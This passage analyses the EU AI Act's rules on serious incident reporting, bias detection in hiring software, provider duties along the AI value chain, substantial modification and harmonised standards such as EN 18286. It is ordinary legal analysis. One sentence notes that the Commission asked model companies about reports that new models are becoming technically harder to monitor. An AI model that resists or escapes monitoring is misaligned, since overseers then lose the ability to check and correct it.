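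The practical argument is better. If every inaccurate record led to a report, authorities would have to find the few patterns that matter among thousands of trivial errors. But scale alone is a poor filter. If a face recognition system leads police to detain one innocent person for a week, the interference with that person's liberty is grave even though no large group is affected. A final version could require a report when a breach is either grave for one person or widespread, which would exclude most clerical mistakes but still cover the detention.

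### Near misses and users' mistakes

Software that helps emergency services to prioritise calls is high-risk under Annex III. Suppose such a program ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, but the dispatcher recognises the symptoms and sends an ambulance in time, and the patient recovers as well as they would have without the error. Because the malfunction led to no harm, Article 73 does not require a report. The European Commission's draft confirms that the Act does not require reports of mere "incidents" and notes that the OECD calls a potentially harmful event a "hazard". OlarteMoure describes the draft as covering systems that cause "or may cause" the listed harms, which is broader than the definition.

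The provider still cannot ignore the near miss. If the same symptoms would produce the same low ranking tomorrow, the program probably presents a risk to health, and Article 20 then requires the provider to investigate and inform the authority immediately. But Article 20 has no template and no deadline in days, and the provider first has to decide that the risk exceeds what is reasonable. The dispatcher's employer may also never mention a mistake that its own staff caught. Authorities will therefore probably receive better information about late ambulances than about near misses.

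Suppose the dispatcher accepts the low ranking, although the caller has described chest pain twice, and the patient dies. Both the program and the dispatcher contributed to the death. Under the draft's causal test, the program is still a cause if a correct ranking would probably have brought the ambulance in time. But the draft excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users.

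A provider should usually fail if it tries to classify the dispatcher's mistake as such an error, because Article 14 already accounts for over-reliance on a program. The exclusion would be more plausible if, for example, the dispatcher had used the program to rank calls in a language for which the instructions expressly forbid it, though even that may be foreseeable if the call centre serves many tourists.

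The draft does not explain what to do when the harm required both an unexpected error and a malfunction. Letting the provider decide alone would be risky, because the provider can avoid a report by blaming the user. After a death, a suspected causal link is enough to require a report, so the safer course is to file an initial report within ten days and let the investigation determine the dispatcher's share of the blame.

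### Bias that appears only in aggregate

Discrimination by a CV-ranking program is harder to date than a death. Return to the program that shortlists 20% of two groups of applicants until an update lowers the rate for one group to 16%. Assume that the groups are younger and older applicants, and that the developer installs the update on 1 March 2028. Its awareness could begin at several points:

| Event | Date | Report due after 15 days |
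|---|---|---|
| Monitoring shows a statistically significant gap | 12 March 2028 | 27 March 2028 |
| Checks rule out a change in the applicants and confirm that the update caused the gap | 26 March 2028 | 10 April 2028 |
| Lawyers conclude that the gap is probably unlawful | 20 April 2028 | 5 May 2028 |
| A court finds discrimination | 3 June 2030 | 18 June 2030 |

The first date is too early to be a general rule, because routine monitoring also produces false alarms. Waiting for a court would defeat the purpose of reporting, which the draft describes as an early warning system. That leaves the two dates in the middle, and the article is of limited help in choosing between them. It lowers the standard of proof for the causal link to a "reasonable likelihood", but contains no such phrase for whether anyone has breached the law.

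The developer often cannot answer that legal question alone. Under EU law, an apparently neutral practice that disadvantages older people is not discrimination if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The employer would have to justify the practice on those grounds. The employer is also the one that breaches discrimination law when it rejects people unlawfully, so the developer may be accusing its own customer by filing a report.

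A standard from EU discrimination law could be adapted for this purpose. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. If the same threshold applied to reporting, the developer would be treated as aware on 26 March, because it would then have good evidence that the program had put older applicants at a disadvantage and no evident justification for it. The EU's data protection authorities take a similar approach to data breaches, treating a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. The draft guidance on Article 73 does not define awareness.

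The developer may have to correct the program before it has to report the incident. On 12 March, it already has some reason to consider that the program no longer performs as its technical file states. It could inform the authority, restore the previous version as a precaution, and find out later whether the alarm was false.

Even an established gap might not meet the draft's requirement of a large scale, for which the Commission has not proposed a numerical threshold. Across the provider's forty customers, 160 people a month lose a place on a shortlist, but only four at each employer. Counting employer by employer would make little sense, since the same update affected all of them. The draft's example for hiring is a system that "excludes" candidates because of ethnicity or gender, and a fall from 20% to 16% is not a complete exclusion. But another example, a biometric system that "frequently"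 misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds, suggests that a difference in rates can be enough.

If the employers are in several countries, the bias may also be a "widespread infringement", which the provider must report within two days. That is the shortest deadline, although bias is the type of harm that takes longest to establish. One version of the definition covers harm to the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where, for instance, the provider is based. The draft describes a collective interest as one that a group shares. This could include equal treatment, but the draft's examples are the environment, public health and democratic institutions.

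All the time limits start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a weak monitoring plan also delays the report. A provider that pools data from all forty employers needs about 11 days to detect the gap and could report it by day 26, when about 140 people will have lost their places. A provider that relies on a single employer's data needs more than 14 months to detect it, and about 2,400 people will have lost their places by the time its report is due. Both providers would have met the 15-day limit, so an authority that wanted to penalise the slower one would have to argue that its monitoring was inadequate under Article 72.

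### Sectors with their own reporting rules

Under Article 73(9), providers of Annex III systems who are already subject to equivalent reporting rules in other EU law need to report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A similar rule covers medical devices.

| Provider | What it must report under Article 73 |
|---|---|
| Developer of a CV-ranking program | All four kinds of harm |
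| Bank that develops its own credit-scoring system | Breaches of fundamental rights obligations only |
| Maker of an AI medical device | Breaches of fundamental rights obligations only |
| Maker of an AI safety component for lifts | All four kinds, possibly in addition to a report under lift law |
| Maker of AI for machinery or aircraft | Nothing |

A bank reports major IT failures to its financial supervisor rather than under the AI Act. It would still have to report discrimination under the Act if its model used postcodes in a way that excluded applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. A medical device maker reports a death from a misread scan under device law, where under-reporting is a known problem.

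The European Commission's draft applies the exception too broadly to critical infrastructure. Because two directives already require operators in sectors such as electricity and water to report disruptions, the Commission concludes that providers of high-risk AI for these sectors must report only breaches of fundamental rights. But the exception in Article 73(9) depends on whether the provider itself is subject to equivalent rules, and those directives mainly bind the operators. A software company that sells a control program to an electricity grid may have no reporting duty under either directive. If the program caused a fatal blackout, the draft would not require the company to report the death. The grid operator would have to report the disruption, possibly without knowing that the software was at fault.

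The draft also contradicts itself on this point, because its earlier paragraphs explain when a provider should treat an operator's report of a disruption as a sign of a serious incident under the AI Act. If providers in these sectors never had to report disruptions, that explanation would be of little use, and the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure would rarely apply. Checking each provider's own duties, as Article 73(9) requires, avoids both problems.

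## Who holds the duties when a system is modified or built on another company's model

So far, the provider of the CV-ranking program has been one company that developed everything itself. Many hiring tools involve several companies. A software firm may rent the language model inside the tool from a much larger company, and an employer may reconfigure the finished product. Article 25 of the AI Act determines when such changes make someone else the provider.

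### How a customer becomes the provider

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
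- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

A recruitment agency that sells the CV-ranking program under its own brand is rebranding it. The agency and the developer may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently. The article does not allow for such a contract in the other two cases.

The new provider needs its own technical file, conformity assessment, monitoring plan and procedure for reporting incidents. The original provider is no longer the provider, but only "of that specific AI system". If one of forty employers substantially modifies its copy of the program, the developer remains the provider for the other thirty-nine.

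The original provider must still help the new one to comply. The Digital Omnibus specified that this help includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The article sets no deadline and does not specify whether "known" limitations include those discovered later. If the original provider finds an age bias in 2029, a copy that an employer modified in 2028 probably has the same fault. The better reading is that the original provider must tell the employer, because the help is meant to let the employer, as the new provider, meet its obligations, and those continue. But the original provider may not know that the modified copy exists. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that the Act does not appear to require anyone who modifies a system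 to notify the original provider.

The original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". A chatbot company can use this exclusion, but the developer of a CV-ranking program cannot, because its program is already high-risk.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a chatbot company that bans high-risk uses in its terms of service would still be the provider of a high-risk system if its advertising or examples promote those uses. For example, if the terms ban its use in hiring but the company advertises that the chatbot can screen CVs, the company would be the provider, and an employer that used the chatbot as advertised would be only a deployer.

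Everyday office use is harder to classify. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Its recruiters rank applicants themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates. If this use changes the assistant's purpose, many ordinary employers will have to write technical files for software they did not develop. If it does not, employers can assess applicants with a tool that nobody has tested for hiring. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate candidates, so comparing candidates is more likely to be covered than summarising CVs.

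### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, or modifies the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the current customer will keep using it. For hiring software, the provider again carries out this assessment itself.

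Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Unless the initial assessment covered these changes, they are probably a substantial modification, and the retailer becomes the provider. Schnurr then considers four smaller changes and leaves their status open:

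- the retailer uses the unchanged tool for all its vacancies;
- it regularly retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications;
- it adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu;
- the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

Using the unchanged tool for all vacancies probably does not make the retailer the provider. Ranking applicants for management jobs departs from the tool's intended purpose, which is defined to include the specific context of use. But a substantial modification must be "a change to an AI system", and the retailer has not changed the tool. It has more likely breached its duty as a deployer to follow the instructions. If the system had not been high-risk, a new purpose could have made the retailer the provider without any technical change.

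A vendor's settings menu may include options the vendor never assessed. If the vendor tested cut-offs that shortlist between 10% and 30% of applicants, a retailer that chooses 25% has made a foreseen change. If the menu also allows 60%, the vendor has made that change possible without assessing it. A vendor can avoid this problem by offering only settings it has tested.

Whether retraining or a new model counts as a substantial modification depends largely on the word "affected". Almost any retraining changes accuracy a little, and even an improvement literally affects compliance. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a general guide to EU product rules, is more practical. As Schnurr explains, its test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and it treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. It also allows a company to repeat only the tests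 that the change concerns. On this approach, retraining that keeps every result within the limits in the technical file would not be a substantial modification.

### Planned changes and weekly updates

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical file. A firm that retrains its model in-house and installs a new version every week may not have a system that "continues to learn", but the firm can reach much the same result through Article 3(23), which excludes planned changes from the definition of substantial modification.

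Neither provision specifies how detailed the plan must be. A sentence such as "we will retrain the model weekly" describes an activity but not its effects. Since the exception covers predetermined changes to performance, the plan should also state how much performance may change. Schnurr likewise concludes that changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, but notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw the initial assessment. The developer of a CV-ranking program could set very wide limits, and nobody outside the company would check them before the program is sold.

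Many small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose the plan allows each weekly update to lower a group's shortlisting rate by up to half a percentage point compared with the previous version. Eight updates could take the rate from 20% to 16% without breaching the limit. If the plan instead limited the total fall from the originally assessed version to one percentage point, the third update would breach the limit by lowering the rate to 18.5%.

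The provider could not enforce either limit by monitoring new applicants. By the earlier monitoring formula, detecting a gap of half a point between two groups requires almost 100,000 applicants per group, or about two years of data from all forty employers. Comparing two versions on the same CVs requires only about 1,600 in the simplest case, where the update removes people from the shortlist and adds nobody.

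Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but warns of the extra burden. Comparing each update with the originally assessed version would cover most of this check with little extra work, because a careful provider tests every update anyway. Schnurr also warns that setting the threshold for substantial modification too low would discourage companies from improving their systems. In mid-2026, the Commission was preparing guidelines on Article 25 and substantial modification.

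### What the employer owes as a deployer

An employer that uses the tool as supplied remains a deployer. Article 26, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, requires it to monitor the tool, keep logs and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. If the employer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose.

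The heaviest duty arises when the employer has reason to consider that using the tool as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use of the tool.

The duty to suspend protects applicants but also discourages reporting. An employer in the middle of a hiring round has a reason to describe a worrying pattern as less than a risk, because it can then keep using the tool. It must inform the provider of such lesser findings only "where relevant".

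### A model update that changes a hiring tool

A software firm might build a hiring tool on a language model that another company offers over the internet. The tool sends the model a job description and a batch of CVs and receives a ranked shortlist with reasons. Forty employers buy the tool. The software firm is the provider because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name.

The model company then replaces its model with a version that performs better on most tasks, but in the hiring tool, the shortlisting rate for older applicants falls from 20% to 16%.

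| Company | What it can see | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | The update and its own general tests, but probably not the shortlisting rates by age | Keep its model documentation up to date and do what its agreement with the firm requires |
| Software firm | Scores and shortlists from all forty employers if it hosts the tool, but not what changed inside the model | Monitor, correct and report, and decide whether the tool needs a new conformity assessment |
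| Employer | Its own applicants and hiring decisions | Monitor as instructed, inform the firm, and suspend use if there may be a risk |

The software firm most likely remains the provider of the hiring tool. It chose a model that another company could replace, and it could have planned for this in its conformity assessment. Article 25 applies to any "third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system, which could be read as making the model company the provider. That reading is unconvincing because the model company changed its own product, perhaps without knowing that the tool existed, and the article deals with suppliers in a separate paragraph.

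If the firm did not plan for the update and the update affects compliance, the tool needs a new assessment while forty employers are already using it. The firm would have to switch the tool off or return to the old model, if the model company still offers it.

Advance notice would prevent much of the harm. If the firm had access to the new version before the switch, it could compare both versions on the same CVs and find the problem before it affected any applicant. Monitoring would take about 11 days to find it. Article 72 requires the firm to monitor the system, but it doesn't oblige the model company to warn the firm of changes.

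### The written agreement with the supplier

That warning has to come from the contract. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The article does not list what the supplier must provide under these headings. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

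The amended article lists AI models among the things a third party may supply. In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duties to model companies and to make breaches punishable. Article 25 contains no penalty, so any fine would have to come under the Act's separate rules on penalties.

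Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes what suppliers might provide for several of the Act's duties. Applied to the hiring tool, the main items are as follows:

| The software firm's duty | What the model company could provide |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The model's intended purpose, known risks, safeguards and the scope of testing |
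| Data governance (Article 10) | The type and quality of the training data, known gaps and results of bias tests |
| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Whether it logs the tool's requests, and access to those logs if the firm suspects a risk |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | How performance varies, what can make it deteriorate, and known vulnerabilities |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | News of significant changes and new risks, and a channel for questions |
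| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Incidents in other systems that use the same model, and corrective measures |

This is a useful starting point for a contract, but Schnurr calls for "timely" updates without proposing a period. The software firm would need to know how many days' notice it will receive, how long the old version will remain available and how quickly the model company will answer questions. A reply after three weeks is of little use to a firm that must report an incident within 15 days. The contract should also specify how long the model company keeps its logs, because the software firm's duty to retain logs covers only those under its control.

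A small software firm may have to accept the model company's standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms, which the firm could cite in negotiations but the model company would not have to accept.

It is also unclear which suppliers the duty covers. Software firms often rent models through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr argues that the duty should cover only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and that information should pass along the chain from one company to the next. This is a strong practical argument because a firm cannot sign an agreement with a company it cannot identify. But Article 25(4) contains no such limit, and Schnurr acknowledges that the article largely leaves open what companies further up the chain owe one another. Under Schnurr's approach, the software firm would depend on a contract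 it has never seen between the cloud company and the model's developer.

Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they knew of and accepted such a use. Article 25(4) has no such exclusion. Both proposals would narrow the duties of companies that sell AI services. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents.

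Trade secrets limit what a supplier will disclose. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check sensitive material and assure the software firm that it is adequate. Sending the material to a public authority instead would be a larger change, because Article 25(4) requires the supplier to help the provider, not the authority.

### The model company's own duties

The model company also has duties that apply whether or not its model is used in a hiring tool. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model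 against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

A software firm that further trains another company's model can become a model provider if it changes the model significantly. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the firm then has a model provider's duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. Training a large model on a few thousand CVs is unlikely to change it that much, but the firm would still be the provider of the hiring tool built on it.

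Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet Articles 53 and 55. Under the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), companies document their models partly to help those that build on them comply with the Act. This documentation complements the agreement under Article 25(4) but cannot replace it, because general documentation will rarely show how a model ranks older applicants for a particular employer. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model companies since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

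The code also regulates how a company divides responsibility for systemic risks internally. A company could, for example, give oversight to a board committee, ownership to the head of a model team, support and monitoring to a risk officer outside that team, and assurance to an internal auditor. It must describe this allocation in its safety framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risks, and it must promote a "healthy risk culture". The checklist in DG CNECT's October 2026 report draws partly on practice in other safety-critical industries.

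The brief accountability clause in Article 17, for providers of high-risk systems, contains no such division. In the chain of three companies, the more detailed rules therefore apply to the company furthest from the applicants. For instance, under the code, the model company needs people to manage and check the risk that its update helps someone carry out cyberattacks. The software firm has to catch the age bias, but it need not separate these roles. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a firm with ten staff cannot fill four separate posts. It could still have the test results approved by someone other than the engineer who installs the update.

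The Commission has begun to question model companies about incidents. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

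These questions test whether the companies learned from the incidents, which a list of incidents would not show. But the Commission depends largely on the companies for the answers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations. The answers also go to the Commission, and Article 55 does not require a model company to tell software firms about an incident. A firm that wants to know whether the model in its hiring tool has failed elsewhere therefore needs a clause in its contract.

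### AI agents built from several companies' parts

Such a clause requires the software firm to know its suppliers, and with AI agents it may not. Schnurr's paper on information sharing describes a financial adviser made up of separate agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk, each of which may run on a different model. The agents may also consult search engines and other online services. A search company may never learn that an agent used its service for a high-risk task, and the connection may last only a moment. Read literally, Article 25(4) could still require a written agreement with the search company, because free services are not usually offered under an open-source licence. Schnurr considers such an agreement infeasible.

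An agent can also move into a high-risk field without anyone planning it. If a manager tells a general office agent to fill a vacancy, for example, it may collect CVs, score them and reject most of the applicants. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it modifies the system's purpose. But the employer could argue that it only gave the agent an everyday task, and the agent's developer could argue that it never intended the agent for hiring. Schnurr finds the article poorly suited to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour. There is also no earlier conformity assessment to measure the change against, because nobody had to assess the agent as a high-risk system.

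According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines cover interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. That would help to classify the office agent as high-risk, but it would not settle whether the employer or the developer was its provider.

Risks can arise between systems even when each complies. In Schnurr's paper on modification, a hospital uses four systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its threshold for raising an alarm on the ward afterwards. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it under a plan made in advance, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward system may miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it.

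Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification. Both must analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but the vendor of the ward system may not know about the update. Only the hospital sees the whole pathway. As a deployer, it must monitor each system on the basis of that system's instructions, which may not mention the others.

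## Standards, guidelines and templates meant to fill the gaps

Lawmakers put broad requirements in the AI Act and left the methods for meeting them to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission also interprets the Act in guidelines and supplies templates for some documents. For example, the Act requires logging to provide "appropriate" traceability. A standard can list the fields a log should contain, and guidelines can explain what traceability is appropriate for hiring software.

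The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. If the developer of a CV-ranking program followed a cited logging standard, an inspector who doubted its logs would have to show why they were inadequate, whereas a developer that used its own method would first have to justify it.

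Guidelines carry no such presumption, and a court can interpret the Act differently. However, guidelines can include interpretations of legal terms, which standards are supposed to leave out under the Commission's assessment checklist.

If standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, which also create a presumption of conformity. The Commission said in its reply that it had no plans to write any. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance for now and to reconsider if the finished standards fell short. A developer might therefore receive an explanation of its duties but not the legal protection that a standard provides.

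### From the 2023 request to the first standard

The Commission sent its request to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The date is in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president. The two bodies gave the work to JTC 21, a joint AI committee they had set up in 2021. They missed the first deadline, April 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the two bodies also missed.

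In an interim review in February 2025, about a dozen officials read all the drafts and found serious problems with their level of technical detail, structure, scope and fit with one another. The Commission also rejected the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a possible shortcut for quality management, because its concept of risk and overall objective differed from those of the Act. A company certified under that standard therefore cannot rely on its certificate to show that it complies with Article 17.

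In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Under these measures, a draft that passes the public enquiry vote can be published without a separate formal vote, according to Longterm Wiki. The draft on quality management was open for comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 and became EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, almost three years and five months after the original request.

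### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), uses "quality" to mean compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. It therefore covers an AI system's whole life, with clauses on data, testing, suppliers, changes, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and "nonconformities", or failures to meet a requirement. Monitoring takes up about two pages and incident reporting about one.

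adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post on the draft, lists what the Commission's request required the standard to cover. The list largely follows the subjects in Article 17, including post-market monitoring and incident reporting. The post also explains that the standard may not permit arbitrary decisions by the provider, such as picking from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 allows. It has no separate rules for small companies, though its drafters tried to avoid requirements that would not suit them.

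The standard still has to leave much to the provider, because it applies to every sector. The same clauses cover a CV-ranking program, a tumour scanner and a border-control system, so they can hardly specify what gap in shortlisting rates a hiring program must detect. An auditor could check that the provider has a monitoring procedure, has put somebody in charge of it and keeps the results. Both providers in the earlier comparison of monitoring plans could probably pass this check, although one would need more than a year to find a fault that the other could find in 11 days.

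The presumption also covers only certain articles. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described the request as covering Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, and the drafts include one on Article 9, but Articles 20, 72 and 73 are not among them. A developer that follows EN 18286 can therefore argue that its procedures for reporting incidents are adequate, but it gets no presumption that it reported a particular incident on time.

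Even the presumption for Article 17 is open to some doubt, because the European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption in Article 40 as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A court would probably still accept it, since the citation would have little purpose if it created no presumption for the one article the standard is about. The standard helps a developer organise its paperwork but is much less help in deciding how closely to monitor, although CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, claims that it "changes everything".

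### The standards still in draft

The Parliament's timeline, last updated in October 2026, lists the remaining standards as still under development. The table shows what exists or is planned for each duty.

| Duty | Harmonised standard | Commission document |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Draft, German comment period ended 11 November 2026 | Guidelines still to come |
| Logging (Article 12) | Draft | Guidelines still to come |
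| Human oversight (Article 14) | Draft, German comment period ended 7 October 2026 | Guidelines still to come |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286, in the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 | Guidelines for small companies still to come |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Procedures only, through EN 18286 | None required |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Procedures only, through EN 18286 | Voluntary template due by September 2027 |
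| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Procedures only, through EN 18286 | Draft guidance since September 2025 |

EN 18286 took almost nine months to go from the end of its enquiry to the Official Journal. If the other standards take as long from the end of the German comment periods, the one on human oversight would reach the Journal around the end of June 2027 and the one on risk management in early August, four months before the rules apply to hiring software.

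Even this estimate may be optimistic, because the drafts on risk and oversight cover more contested questions than who signs a test report. Four months may be enough to add a field to a log, but it is probably too short to study how recruiters use a program, redesign the screen and test it again. A developer that starts its oversight tests before the standard is final must choose its own method and hope it will comply.

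The late standards also make EN 18286 harder to use. Its draft has an annex on how it fits with the other harmonised standards, but a developer setting up a quality management system now has no final standard to follow for the risk management part. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026 and refers companies to the voluntary code of practice, which gives them no presumption of conformity.

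### The guidelines on classification

The Commission has made most progress on guidelines about which systems are high-risk. It published a draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a deadline of 2 February, as Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The draft has three parts, which cover general principles, AI in regulated products, and the uses listed in Annex III. It contains many examples, but the Commission says they are not exhaustive and may update them. The comment period ended on 23 June, and the Commission had set no clear date for a final version when it published the draft.

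Further guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers are still to come. They matter most for terms that a standards committee should not interpret, such as "acceptable" risk in Article 9 or "control" over logs in Article 19.

In January 2026, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a European Parliament committee that the postponement would give "a bit more time to work on either guidelines or specification or standards". All three could make the law clearer, but guidelines would not give a developer the presumption of conformity.

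### A mandatory form for deployers and a voluntary one for providers

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it, and to update the assessment if relevant elements change. They will have to use a Commission template for this. The duty mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. A ministry that uses the CV-ranking program would have to assess it, but a supermarket chain normally would not.

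In November 2026, the Commission asked for comments by 15 January 2027 on a draft template for this assessment. According to Uuk's newsletter, the AI Office developed the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and it comes with a draft explanatory notice. Deployers could volunteer to test it. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The Commission plans to turn it into an automated online tool. The duty applies from 2 December 2027.

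The ministry must use a fixed form even though it sees only its own applicants. The developer may hold data from all its customers, but the template for its monitoring plan is voluntary. The difference is partly justified because the ministry sends its results to an authority, which can compare them more easily if they follow the same structure. An authority sees the monitoring plan only if it asks for the technical file.

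A mandatory form does not guarantee a good assessment. The template follows the headings in Article 27, which include the people affected, the risks to them, human oversight and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The ministry could fill in every section and still conclude, with little evidence, that the risk to older applicants is low.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

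Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, objects to private committees making rules that affect fundamental rights. Its complaint led the European Ombudsman to open an inquiry in September 2025. The group wants CEN and CENELEC to publish minutes and working documents, disclose who the experts work for, and make consultants name the clients they represent. It relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

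The Observatory and the Commission disagree even about who sits on JTC 21. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, the Observatory counted 143 members, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% academia and 9% civil society. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The difference may depend partly on whether self-employed consultants count as independent. Outsiders cannot check either figure because the membership list does not show whom the experts work for, and the Commission has no official statistics of its own.

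Under the committee's code of conduct, participants may not reveal who said what, or who that person works for, unless official minutes include the information or the person agrees. The European Commission wrote in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was a key principle of standard-setting and part of the same code. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that it had to refuse access to drafts and minutes because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that a standard has no legal effect before it is cited, so the court's 2024 ruling does not cover preparatory documents.

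The Ombudsman did not consider the matter settled, noting in her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission's argument about legal effect is sound for a company that wants to know which rules bind it today, but weaker for someone who wants to influence those rules, because a standard's content is fixed by the time it is cited. The commercial argument is also weaker for names of employers than for draft texts, because people buy standards for their content.

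Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but the text can be hard to find. Under the blog post about EN 18286, one reader asked whether people outside the process could see the draft. The free sample contains little more than the table of contents and part of the introduction, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers the full standard for sale. Since the Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, a rejected applicant who knows that EN 18286 exists should now be able to request it from the Commission without paying.

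Defenders of the system mainly cite expertise, speed and the voluntary status of standards. The argument from expertise is the strongest, because committees need people who have built AI systems, and the companies that will use a standard can tell whether its tests are workable. Industry also shares the work with other groups. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

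The EU helps fund this work through operating grants that average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, covering all areas of standardisation, not only AI. The Commission nevertheless acknowledges that such groups struggle with the cost and length of the process and with a lack of specialist skills. Groups that cannot afford to send an expert to every meeting can make only limited use of a committee seat.

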